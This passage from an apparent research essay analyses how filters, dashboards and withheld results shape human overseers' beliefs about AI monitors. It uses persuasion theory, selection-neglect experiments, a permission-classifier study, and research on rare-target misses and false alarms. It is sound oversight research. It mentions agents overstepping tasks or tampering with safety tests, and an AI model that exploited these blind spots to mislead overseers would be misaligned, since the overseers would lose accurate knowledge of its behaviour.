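All this assumes that the overseer updates correctly. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) considers receivers who know the signal structure but give the wrong weight to their prior or to the signal. Green is 7/3 times as likely from an adequate monitor as from an inadequate one. An overseer who saw green, ignored the prior and used only that ratio would put the probability that the monitor is adequate at 0.7. Publishing the filter's exact rule would not fix this error.

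### Comparing two filters

A company choosing between filters needs to compare them before it knows what they will show. Blackwell (1951) studied a general version of this problem in *Comparison of Experiments*. His "experiment" is what economists now call a signal structure. One experiment is more informative than another if it lets a decision-maker do at least as well in every decision problem.

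Checking every decision problem is impossible, but if you can imitate experiment B by adding random noise to experiment A's signals, then A is at least as informative as B. Blackwell proved this and showed that the converse holds when there are only two states. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953), he credits Sherman and Stein with proving the equivalence for experiments with finitely many outcomes and extends the result to infinitely many.

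The team's dashboard is a noisy version of a truthful one, since you could produce it by turning 3/7 of the truthful dashboard's red lights green. The truthful dashboard is therefore at least as good for every overseer. The same reasoning ranks two filters from the previous section whose queues both had 75% precision. The harsher filter passed a tenth as many flags, both true and false, as the milder one. You could imitate it by discarding nine in ten cases from the milder queue at random, so the milder queue is more informative even though the precision is the same.

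For the same reason, no queue can be more informative than the full set of transcripts and scores from which the filter selected it. However, Blackwell's comparison assumes that reading takes no effort, and a shorter queue can be better in models that account for that effort.

Many pairs of filters cannot be ranked. Suppose a second, more cautious dashboard shows green for 80% of adequate monitors and for no inadequate ones. An overseer who requires a belief of at least 0.5 that a monitor is adequate would make 94 right decisions out of 100 with this dashboard and 70 with the team's.

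But another overseer might think switching off a monitor is so dangerous that they would do it only if their belief that it was adequate fell below 0.05. Red on the cautious dashboard lowers that belief only to about 0.08, so they would never switch anything off, and the dashboard would be useless to them. Red on the team's dashboard proves that a monitor is inadequate, so they could safely switch off the 40 bad monitors it marks red. With two states, the choice between dashboards depends on two error rates. The team's dashboard has a 43% rate of false greens and no false reds, while the cautious one has no false greens and a 20% rate of false reds.

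Blackwell's ordering still applies when an overseer has no decision to make and just wants accurate beliefs. Pruss (2025) connects it to proper scoring rules, which are accuracy measures, such as squared error, that reward people for stating their honest probabilities. A higher-ranked experiment gives at least as much expected accuracy under every such rule. So two overseers can both be calibrated while one has much more accurate beliefs than the other.

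### Why the rule must bind the team

The team reaches 60% reliance only if it cannot break its own rule. Once it knows that a monitor is inadequate, it would always prefer to show green. An overseer who expected this would learn nothing from green, keep the initial 0.3 probability that the monitor is adequate, and never rely on it. In Bergemann and Morris's model, the designer commits to the rule before the state of the world is settled.

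Kamenica and Gentzkow acknowledge that this is a strong assumption but list settings that come close to meeting it. US prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and major medical journals won't consider a clinical trial unless its researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. Schools commit to grading policies in advance. A dashboard comes close if software calculates the colour from a published formula and nobody on the team can override it.

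Partial commitment may be more realistic. Frechette (2017) presents an experiment in which a sender chooses a strategy, learns the colour of a ball and can then secretly revise the strategy. The original choice still determines the message with some fixed probability. Similarly, suppose a dashboard follows an honest rule, but the team sometimes gets the chance to override it and always uses that chance to turn a red light green. If this happens for 3/7 of inadequate monitors, the dashboard is identical to the biased one the team would have designed. Above that rate, a monitor with a green light has less than a 0.5 chance of being adequate, and an informed overseer should ignore the light. The overseer therefore needs to know the override rate as well as the rule.

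Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other form of communication between the same two parties gives the sender more than full commitment does. So 60% is the most any team could achieve, with or without a binding rule, against an overseer who starts at 0.3, has no other evidence and reasons correctly.

### What does a blank dashboard mean?

In many companies, the team doesn't commit to what it will report, but outsiders can check whatever it does report, so it can leave out a test result but can't fake one. Economists call this voluntary disclosure, and under some conditions the team reveals everything.

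Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains why with an example about boxes of apples. A box can hold up to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many are in it and is not allowed to lie. If the seller says there are at least six, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. If the seller says nothing, buyers should assume the box is empty.

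Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but can't misstate them. Buyers treat anything he withholds as very unfavourable, so he does best by disclosing everything. Economists call this process unravelling.

Suppose a dashboard has a space for the monitor's latest recall figure, which teams may leave blank. Recall is equally likely to be 90%, 70%, 50% or 30%, and each team wants the overseer's estimate to be as high as possible. If every team left the space blank, the overseer would estimate 60%, so teams with 90% or 70% would do better to post their figures. A blank would then mean 50% or 30%, and the overseer's estimate would fall to 40%, so teams with 50% would post theirs too. Only teams with 30% would have no reason to post, so the overseer would conclude that a blank meant 30%.

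The argument holds only if the overseer is sure that a result exists. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers one reason why managers withhold forecasts and similar facts that would affect only their company's share price, which is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager has anything to report. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) develops this idea. Similarly, an overseer looking at the dashboard may not be able to tell whether a team withheld a poor result or never ran the test.

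| Chance that the team ran no test | Results that the team posts | What a blank means to an informed overseer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90%, 70% and 50% | Recall of 30% |
| 10% | 90%, 70% and 50% | Average recall of about 39% |
| 50% | 90% and 70% | Average recall of about 53% |

In the last row, the overseer estimates 53% for a team whose monitor has a recall of 30%, 23 points too high. The overseer is still calibrated, because recall among the teams that leave a blank averages 53%, but can't tell the bad monitors from the untested ones. An overseer who treated a blank as uninformative would estimate 60%. If every team had run the test, those with a recall of 50% or 30% would hide their results from this overseer, and the true average among them would be 40%.

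The same uncertainty also hurts the team. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) studies a sender who can't commit and may have run no experiment. In the dashboard case, the overseer has to treat "we have no results" like a red result, or every team with a red result would claim to have no results. Some adequate monitors would then go unused because no one had tested them, and the team could no longer reach 60% reliance.

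Later events can expose withholding. Jung and Kwon note that if investors learn bad news independently and managers then release information showing that things aren't so bad, the managers probably had that information all along. An overseer could apply the same reasoning if a team posted a recall figure of 50% the day after a serious incident.

A dashboard with no alerts is harder to interpret than a missing test result. Grossman's seller can prove that a box is full by letting buyers count the apples, but a team whose agents did nothing harmful has no incident to show. Its dashboard looks the same as one with a broken monitor, or one whose owner is hiding the alerts. Unravelling can't begin unless the team has some other way to prove good news, such as a test of whether known harmful cases get through. Anthropic's eleven-month lapse with contractor traffic led to a lack of alerts that didn't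 require anyone to hide anything.

### When there is too much to show

Even an honest team can't show an overseer everything. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can absorb only a few of the salesman's facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one shown.

Suppose a team tests its monitor on 20 sets of harmful transcripts and presents the three highest recall figures, 95%, 90% and 86%. If recall on each set were equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, the top three of 20 results would be expected to be about this high, even though the average would be only 50%. An overseer who knows there were 20 tests can allow for this, but one who thinks there were only three would estimate the monitor's recall at about 90%.

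The number of tests is therefore as important as the results. Milgrom's proof of full disclosure assumes that the buyer can verify a claim such as "I have reported everything I know", and he suggests modelling concealment by making the buyer unsure how many facts there are. An overseer faces the same uncertainty if they can check every posted result but have no list of the tests the team ran.

### Filters that nobody designed to persuade

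Many filters aren't designed to persuade anyone. An engineer might cut thousands of flags to 50 because reviewers have time for only that many, without caring what anyone concludes about the monitor. Bayes plausibility and Blackwell's ordering still apply, because they concern signal structures regardless of why someone chose them. The 60% limit also holds. When there is no real designer, Bergemann and Morris recommend treating the designer as a metaphor and using the theory to find the range of outcomes that any information could produce.

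An engineer has no reason to choose the design with false greens at 3/7, but an accidental filter can mislead people more than a strategic one. Suppose an engineer makes the dashboard turn red in any week with more than 40 confirmed harmful cases, to warn of bad behaviour by agents. Agents produce 100 harmful transcripts a week. In the pipeline from the previous section, an adequate monitor with 80% recall leads to 60 confirmed cases, while an inadequate one with 40% recall leads to 30. Ignoring chance variation, the dashboard is red for every adequate monitor and green for every inadequate one.

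An overseer who takes a green light to mean that the monitor works would be wrong every time. If 30% of monitors are adequate, this overseer's average belief that a monitor is adequate would be 0.7. But an overseer who knows the rule and the number of harmful transcripts could identify every bad monitor from the same lights.

Unravelling depends most on the team's motive. If the team ran no test half the time and posted every result it had, the average recall behind a blank would be 60%. An overseer who assumed the team was hiding poor results would estimate 53%, and one who also assumed a test always existed would estimate 30%. Both estimates are too low, so too much suspicion causes miscalibration just as too much trust does. To interpret a blank correctly, an overseer needs to know how often the team runs tests and whether it chooses which results to post.

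Motives probably matter more for published figures than for a reviewer's daily queue, because a developer benefits when outsiders trust its monitoring. Anthropic didn't publish how often synthetic attacks reached a person. If it had that figure and withheld it, that would suggest the figure was poor. But Anthropic said it had not tested the later steps extensively, which makes it more likely that no reliable figure existed. An overseer who accepts that explanation shouldn't treat the missing figure as strong evidence against the pipeline, but still doesn't know the pipeline's end-to-end recall.

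## Do people correct for what they are not shown?

Many people don't correct for what they are not shown, even when they know how the filter works. Economists have tested this in laboratories with numbers, coloured balls and dice, where the researcher knows the right answer and can pay participants for getting close to it. The usual mistake, called selection neglect, is to treat a selected sample as if it were random. It is much more common in some tasks than in others.

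### Averaging the visible numbers

*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) reports an experiment at the University of Bonn in which participants estimated the average of six numbers that a computer drew at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each participant first saw one of the six numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as the guess. If there were fewer than three of these, it added numbers from the other side to make three. Participants knew this rule and had to pass a quiz on it before starting.

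The correction is fairly easy. Someone who guessed "above 100" knows that any missing number must be 50, 70 or 90, which average 70. In one task, participants saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, with two numbers missing. Counting each missing number as 70 gives an estimate of 110, while averaging only the visible numbers gives 130. The median answer was 120. A control group saw the same four numbers plus a 70 in place of each missing one, and its median answer was 110.

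Enke scored each answer for neglect, with 0 for the correct estimate and 1 for the plain average of the visible numbers. The average score was about 0.5, but few people consistently made half of the correction. For 60% of participants, the most common score was either 0 or 1. About half of the participants answered consistently enough to have a stable method, and 87% of those either corrected fully or ignored the missing numbers.

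In the pipeline described earlier, 75% of the queue was harmful but only 7.4% of the monitor's flags were right. If overseers behaved like Enke's participants, some would estimate that 7% of the flags were right and others 75%, and an average of about 40% would hide that split.

The people who ignored the missing numbers mostly had the skill to correct for them. When Enke asked participants for the expected average of ten numbers that were all above 100, almost 80% got it right. In another version of the experiment, the computer showed participants four of eight numbers, chosen at random. Selection could no longer bias the sample, and participants only had to count each missing number as 100. They still ignored the missing numbers about as often as before. Enke concludes that, for many people, the missing numbers never came to mind.

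Participants neglected the missing numbers more when the arithmetic was harder. Enke compared two versions in which a missing number was always 70 for anyone who had guessed "above 100", so both required the same correction. The high numbers were all 130 in the simple version and ranged from 104 to 150 in the complex one. Neglect was 0.2 to 0.3 higher in the complex version, even though participants spent longer on it. Working on the visible numbers seems to have left them with less attention for the missing ones.

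| Version of the task | Average neglect | Median neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Original task, repeated with new participants | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Original task with a reminder | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Simple numbers | 0.13 | 0 |
| Complex numbers, but only two of them to average | 0.22 | 0 |

The reminder was a one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers that the computer didn't show. Enke estimates that it reduced neglect by about half. The hint didn't explain the calculation, so it could help only people who already knew what to do once they thought of the missing numbers. Feedback was less useful. Participants who first did six practice tasks and learned the true average after each round showed as much neglect as everyone else.

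### Always red, rarely blue

López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022), in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, used a filter more like a monitoring queue, which displays many alerts and few uneventful cases. Each participant had a virtual urn of 100 red and blue balls, of which 10, 40 or 60 were red, with equal probability. In each of ten rounds the computer drew five balls, putting each one back before drawing the next. It showed the participant every red draw but only 10% of the blue ones. The participant then guessed how many of the 100 balls were red and could win €10 for a correct guess.

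Suppose 40 of the balls are red. Over the ten rounds, the computer would draw about 20 red balls and 30 blue ones. It would show all 20 red draws and about three of the blue ones, so 20 of the 23 visible draws, or 87%, would be red. The filter multiplies the odds of red by 10, just as the second stage in the earlier pipeline multiplied the odds of harm by 37.5.

| Red balls in the urn | Expected share of visible draws that are red |
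|---|---|
| 10 | 53% |
| 40 | 87% |
| 60 | 94% |

All three percentages are closer to 60 than to 40 or 10, so anyone who took the visible draws at face value would tend to guess 60 whatever was in the urn.

The researchers varied what participants knew about the filter. One group knew the exact rule. Another knew that the computer drew five balls each round and hid some of them, but did not know the rule for hiding them. The last group knew only that they would see between zero and five draws per round.

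| What participants knew | Guesses of 60 red balls | Average guess in the last round | Participants who won the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact rule | 31.3% | 36.6 | 54.8% |
| That some draws were hidden | 53.1% | 51.0 | 46.8% |
| Neither | 56.6% | 49.8 | 38.7% |

On average, a third of urns hold 60 red balls, and participants who knew the rule chose 60 about that often. The other two groups chose it far too often, and increasingly so in later rounds. The difference between those two groups was too small to distinguish from chance, so the warning alone had little or no effect.

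Enke's reminder was also short, but it worked much better, probably because his participants already knew the rule and only had to remember the missing numbers to correct for them. The participants who got only a warning knew that draws were missing but could not work out what they were.

It is less clear that these participants were being irrational. Without the rule, the problem has no single right answer, as with the die in the previous section. But they had good reason to be unsure. They knew that no urn was more than 60% red, and many of them saw samples that were almost entirely red. Even so, they were as confident in their guesses as the participants who knew the rule, and average confidence rose over the rounds in all three groups. (The researchers paid for correct guesses but not for accurate confidence ratings.)

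López-Pérez and colleagues point out that a careful reasoner could believe for some time that nothing was hidden, because a round with one visible ball or none fits that belief well. This defence works for people whose urns held 10 or 40 red balls. People with 60 should eventually have noticed that something was hidden, but there is no sign in the data that they did.

Training in statistics made no difference. In the group that got only the warning, people who did better on a test of careful thinking followed the visible share more closely, which made their guesses worse. Each group had 62 undergraduates in a single session, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between people who knew the rule and people who didn't is too large to attribute to chance.

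### Why knowing the rule isn't always enough

Many of Enke's participants ignored the missing numbers even though they knew the rule, while participants who knew the rule for the urn corrected for it almost perfectly on average. López-Pérez and colleagues suggest that the results differ because Enke's task was more complex. With the urn, participants only need to count the red draws and divide by the total number of draws. If 20 of 50 draws were red, the answer is 40%. They don't need to know that the computer shows 10% of blue draws. Enke's participants had to notice how many numbers were missing, work out what they were worth and average six numbers, for each of two sets of numbers on the same screen.

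Enke's own results support this explanation. In his simple version, median neglect was zero and average neglect was 0.13, close to the result with the urn.

The urn experiment may also have missed some neglect of the hidden draws because it allowed only three answers. A participant who thought 45% of the balls were red would still have guessed 40% and been right. About 16% of the guesses by people who knew the rule fitted the visible share of red better than the true share, so a minority may still have neglected the hidden draws.

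Counting works with the urn because every red ball is visible, but an overseer can't rely on counting because a monitoring queue leaves out some of the harmful transcripts.

### Trusting silence

The theory of unravelling predicts that readers will assume the worst about a withheld result. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested this at Harvard Business School with 324 people, mostly undergraduates. The figures here come from a 2018 revision, and the paper appeared in a journal in 2021.

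In each of 45 rounds, a sender learned a secret number from 1 to 5 and either reported it truthfully or said nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. If everyone reasoned as the theory assumes, senders would report every number except perhaps 1, and receivers would take silence to mean 1.

Senders reported nearly all the 4s and 5s, but without feedback they withheld almost 60% of the 2s and about 90% of the 1s. When senders reported nothing, receivers guessed too high.

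| Version | True average behind silence, all rounds | Average guess, all rounds | True average, last 15 rounds | Average guess, last 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed roles, no feedback | 1.73 | 2.24 | 1.59 | 2.18 |
| Changing roles, no feedback | 1.80 | 2.28 | 1.67 | 2.09 |
| Changing roles, feedback | 1.68 | 1.90 | 1.46 | 1.50 |

Receivers partly corrected for silence. If silence carried no information, the best guess would be 3. Without feedback, receivers moved about 60% of the way from 3 to the true average. But senders could still exploit the remaining error. A sender with a 2 did better by saying nothing, because receivers who saw no number guessed above 2 on average.

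Senders were later asked what receivers had guessed after seeing no report, and their answers were accurate on average. People from the same pool did worse as receivers. In the version where people changed roles and got no feedback, receivers thought senders had reported 28% of the 2s, when the true figure was 43%, so experience of hiding bad numbers hadn't made them suspicious enough of other senders.

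Higher stakes didn't help either. Jin and colleagues had some receivers guess once more for ten times the usual payment, and those receivers lost about the same share of their possible earnings as before.

Feedback did help in the third version, where each receiver learned the secret number after every round. By the last 15 rounds, the error had nearly disappeared. After round 45, the researchers also showed participants the total number of times senders had reported and withheld each number, which was enough to calculate the average number behind a silence. Guesses didn't improve significantly over the next five rounds. Five rounds is a short test, but people seem to have learned more from seeing the number after each round than from seeing the totals.

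Enke's participants also got feedback, but it didn't help them. They got far less of it than Jin and colleagues' receivers, and their errors were harder to learn from. The receivers could improve just by guessing lower, whereas ignoring the missing numbers made Enke's participants estimate too high after a high first guess and too low after a low one. Overseers are worse off than both groups, because ordinarily nobody tells them what was in the transcripts the filter held back.

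### Learning from other people's investments

People often judge a decision by looking at others who have already made it, which creates another kind of filter. *Everyday econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2023) studied this with an investment game. Each project consisted of three ten-sided dice and succeeded if they added up to at least 22. An investor saw only one of the dice and decided whether to pay €1 for a project that would return €3.40 if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. To break even, the investor needed a success probability of at least 29%.

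Participants knew all of this, so they could have worked out the odds. They also had a record of how other people's projects had turned out, but it included only the projects those people had chosen to invest in.

Suppose your die shows 6. The other two must add up to at least 16, which happens in 15 of 100 combinations, so investing isn't worthwhile. But suppose the other investors see a different die from yours and invest only when it shows 6 or more. Half of the projects in which your die shows 6 never enter the record, and all of those would have failed. The recorded success rate is therefore 30%, which makes the investment look barely worthwhile.

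An investor who wants to maximise average earnings should invest only on a 9 or a 10. The theory predicts that investors who trust the record will invest on a 6 or higher.

The researchers tested this on 192 people in a Berlin laboratory. The table covers the last five of 20 rounds and shows the share of the ten die values on which participants chose to invest.

| What the record contained | Share of die values |
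|---|---|
| All projects, including those that others rejected | 28% |
| Only projects in which others had invested | 36% |
| The same, but with a computer that invested only in successes replacing one person in each group | 42% |
| Only projects in which others had invested, with everyone seeing the same die | 29% |

The selected record raised investment by 8 percentage points. Adding a perfectly informed investor raised it further, because the record then contained even fewer failures. A better second-stage filter makes a monitor look better than it is in the same way. The bias disappeared when everyone saw the same die. The other investors' choices then depended only on a number the participant could also see, so the record for each number was representative.

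Barron and colleagues then ran a simpler online experiment in which each person played once. Participants also chose among lotteries with stated probabilities. One set used the true probabilities of success with the dice, and another used the misleading ones implied by the record, so the researchers could see which set each person's dice choices resembled. In the main version, with 202 people, 47% made exactly the choices they made with the misleading probabilities, and only 3% clearly matched the true ones. About 80% showed some neglect, including people who were partly misled or who invested even more than the record justified.

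The 80% figure probably overstates selection neglect. People also invested too much in this game when they had no record, perhaps because the dice are hard to reason about, and the method would classify some of them as naive. The researchers partly addressed this by lowering the winning total from 22 to 17. Choices made without a record then came closer to the correct ones, but the share of people showing some neglect with a record stayed at about 80%.

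Using two dice instead of three reduced the neglect, but most of it remained. Leading questions meant to make people think about the problem had no effect, nor did an extra table that drew attention to the missing projects. Enke's reminder may have worked better because his participants could easily make the correction once they thought of it. With three dice, someone who notices that failures are missing still has to do a difficult calculation.

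People sometimes correct partly for what they are not shown. In *Endogenous sample selection* (Esponda and Vespa, 2018), participants also learned from data that other decision-makers had shaped. Almost nobody corrected for the selection optimally, but people followed simple rules of thumb that partly accounted for it and reduced their mistakes.

### From students to trained reviewers

The participants in these experiments were mostly students or people recruited online, and they spent between ten minutes and two hours on an artificial problem. Reviewers of AI transcripts may work with the same filter for months. They can ask colleagues how it works, and their job is to be suspicious. These differences could make them better than the participants at allowing for what they don't see.

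Expertise alone may not be enough to make people correct for what they aren't shown. López-Pérez and colleagues describe research by Koehler and Mercer (2009) on advertisements for mutual funds. Fund companies advertise their best-performing funds, but both professional and amateur investors responded as if the companies had chosen the funds at random. People also fail to correct fully outside the laboratory. Jin and colleagues cite a study of films that distributors withheld from critics before release. These films tended to be worse, but audiences didn't fully account for that.

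The experiments were also easier than real oversight in several ways. Enke's participants got a complete description of the filter and a quiz on it. They had no other work to do and earned money for accurate answers. A reviewer faces several filters in a row, often with unknown error rates, while reading long transcripts. If averaging a few awkward numbers is enough to make people forget about missing data, following an agent through hundreds of steps may well do the same.

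Enke's participants had to state an estimate and knew that it would count. A reviewer, by contrast, is focused on whether each transcript is harmful, and may form a belief about the monitor's reliability without consciously considering it.

The percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to reviewers, but reviewers probably err in the same direction. Those who see a filtered queue are likely to think the monitor's flags are more precise than they are, especially if nobody has told them what the filter removes.

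The experiments are less informative about recall, because most participants who knew the rule could calculate the right answer, while an overseer who sees only the queue can't. The participants closest to that overseer knew only that some draws were hidden, and they were more confident than their information justified.

### No direct test with AI monitors

No published experiment appears to have asked people to judge the reliability of an AI monitor or classifier from a filtered sample of its output. The nearest research is on how people check AI suggestions. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions from an AI system. The researchers varied the quality of the first three suggestions. When participants had to correct the errors they flagged, they became less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions. This is evidence of how workload affects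 people's verdicts on individual suggestions, but it doesn't show what they would have concluded about the system if a filter had chosen the suggestions.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) studied a setting closer to a real filter. They used an online fact-checking experiment to work out which cases an AI system should decide alone and which should go to people. Participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement, and they put in less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and send people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's predictions. People working under that policy would see only the AI's least confident predictions. If they took those cases as typical, they would underrate the AI and might give its predictions even less weight.

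## What does showing overseers more cases cost?

Showing overseers every case would avoid any distortion from filtering, but it would take far more reading time. People also tend to miss more of the harmful cases when they work through long runs of mostly harmless ones. The table shows the reading time for the pipeline described earlier, at ten minutes a case.

| What the overseer reads | Cases a week | Harmful cases | Share that is harmful | Reading time |
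|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filtered queue | 80 | 60 | 75% | 13 hours |
| All of the monitor's flags | 1,079 | 80 | 7.4% | 180 hours |
| All transcripts | 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% | 16,700 hours |

Without the second-stage filter, the company would need four or five full-time reviewers instead of one person for two days. They would see 20 more harmful transcripts, but each would take more than eight hours of extra reading to find, compared with 13 minutes in the filtered queue. They still wouldn't see the 20 others that the monitor missed. At the same pace, Anthropic would need more than 400 people to read its 100,000 or so flags a week.

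These figures assume that reviewers judge the thousandth case as carefully as the first, which is unlikely.

### One dangerous command among the harmless ones

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic compared its classifier with people in a controlled study. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment, where they approved or rejected the agent's actions one at a time. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

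The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. The other two numbers in the table are calculated from these.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
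| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding a human check after the classifier would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier caught, but only 5% of those it missed. These six extra cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but the testers seem to have been least useful on the commands where a second check was most needed.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue could explain the drop, but it can't be the main reason testers did badly, since they missed about 83% even when they were fresh. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

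The study has other limits. The testers weren't protecting their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than real users, and Anthropic was testing its own product. The 89% also doesn't account for harmless commands the classifier would have blocked, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The earlier test on employees' sessions suggests that this classifier would have blocked few harmless commands. Real users may well do better than 13.6%, but their rate would have to be more than six times as high to match the classifier's.

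Anthropic's figures from real use are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Users approve 97% of single permission prompts, but even a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9% if one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which is more informative because it suggests that they do read some of what they are asked to approve. But people reject plans for many reasons besides danger, such as preferring a different design.

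Some users stop reviewing altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving AI agents and users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files.

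Sending people fewer prompts may not be enough to make them careful. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested a design in which users wrote rules in advance about what an agent could do, what it could never do and when it had to ask. These users saw fewer prompts about actions that overstepped the task than users of the other designs did, but they approved more of those actions. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead, users had approved 133. Filtering may partly explain this, because users were prompted only about actions they had chosen to decide case by case.

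A reviewer with a queue of transcripts has no other task, unlike someone approving an agent's commands, who usually wants to get back to their own project. The reviewer is more like a radiologist or baggage screener.

### Rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search artificial images of baggage. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts that the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe describes another experiment, in which volunteers missed about 20% of guns and knives when half of the bags contained one, and about 40% of the same weapons when 2% did.

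In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) looked for the effect in a working clinic. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with visible cancer and 50 healthy ones to the normal workload of 14 radiologists. About 1% of the scans the radiologists read in that period showed cancer. Nine months after that period ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 test scans in a laboratory session of about three hours.

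| | In the clinic, about 1% with cancer | In the laboratory, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy scans called abnormal | 20% | 27% |

Radiologists missed 15 cancers in the clinic, and all six radiologists found seven of those in the laboratory. The settings differed in other ways besides the share of cases with cancer, but Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should, if anything, have tried harder when they thought the patients were real. The difference in false alarms could be due to chance.

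One explanation is that people become less willing to call a doubtful case positive when positives are rare. This is often sensible, since a doubtful sign is then more likely to be a false alarm. It becomes a problem when missing a positive is much worse than raising a false alarm, as it is in cancer screening and probably in monitoring AI agents.

Boredom may also matter. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had people look for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some participants and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the participant had been thinking about something else. In data from 60 people, mind wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect, although the researchers think rarity probably also has some direct effect.

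As a rough estimate for the example, if reviewers missed 12% of the harmful transcripts in the filtered queue, they would find 53 of the 60. If they missed 30% when reading all the flags, they would find 56 of the 80, which is three more for an extra 167 hours of reading. If they missed more than about 34%, they would find fewer than with the filter.

These miss rates come from X-rays, so they may not hold for transcripts. The 30% miss rate is probably too high for the full set of flags, because 7.4% of those flags are harmful, compared with about 1% of the scans in the clinic. Some laboratory misses also come from people pressing "absent" too quickly, which is less likely in a ten-minute review.

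Reading all the flags would still correct one false belief, about the monitor's precision. A team that confirmed 56 of 1,079 flags would estimate it at 5.2%, which is a little below the true 7.4% but much closer than the 75% estimate from the filtered queue.

Reviewers can miss an unusual kind of harm even when a high share of the cases they see are harmful. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, if three quarters of the cases in a queue were harmful but nearly all of those involved deleted files, reviewers might still overlook one that involved tampering with a safety test.

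Experiments with added targets suggest the same. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) gave students 250 displays, 10% of which contained a target, and mixed in extra displays with targets. After each extra display, the computer pointed out where the target was. The students found more of the targets in the original 250 displays, with hardly any more false alarms. But when they had to look for two different letters, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra displays.

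### False alarms, compliance and reliance

People who have dealt with many false alarms may respond slowly to a true one or ignore it. Axelsson expected this "cry-wolf effect" in intrusion detection. Researchers who study it follow Joachim Meyer in distinguishing two responses to an alarm system: compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance, which is relaxing when it doesn't. An overseer complies with a monitor by taking its flags seriously and relies on it by leaving unflagged transcripts unread.

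In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this with 32 students in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006). Each student used a joystick to keep a moving object on target while watching a gauge for system failures. The gauge was hard to read, and most of the students had an automated voice alarm to help. Half of the 80 scored rounds included a failure.

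| Alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Failures missed by the alarm | Average time to report a failure after a true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.69 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.37 seconds |

Students without an alarm took 0.91 seconds, so those with many false alarms were slower than if they'd had no alarm, and they were also less accurate at detecting failures. Students whose alarm often missed failures still responded quickly when it did sound, so the misses hadn't reduced their compliance.

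False alarms also affected reliance. The alarm in that group never missed a failure, so students could have ignored the gauge whenever the alarm was silent. But their joystick control suffered even then, which suggests that they kept checking the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people come to see the whole system as unreliable, without distinguishing false alarms from misses.

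The groups had only about eight people each, and other experiments have had different results. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots did a flying task while an alert system monitored for nearby aircraft. As false alerts became more common, the pilots complied less but did better at the flying task.

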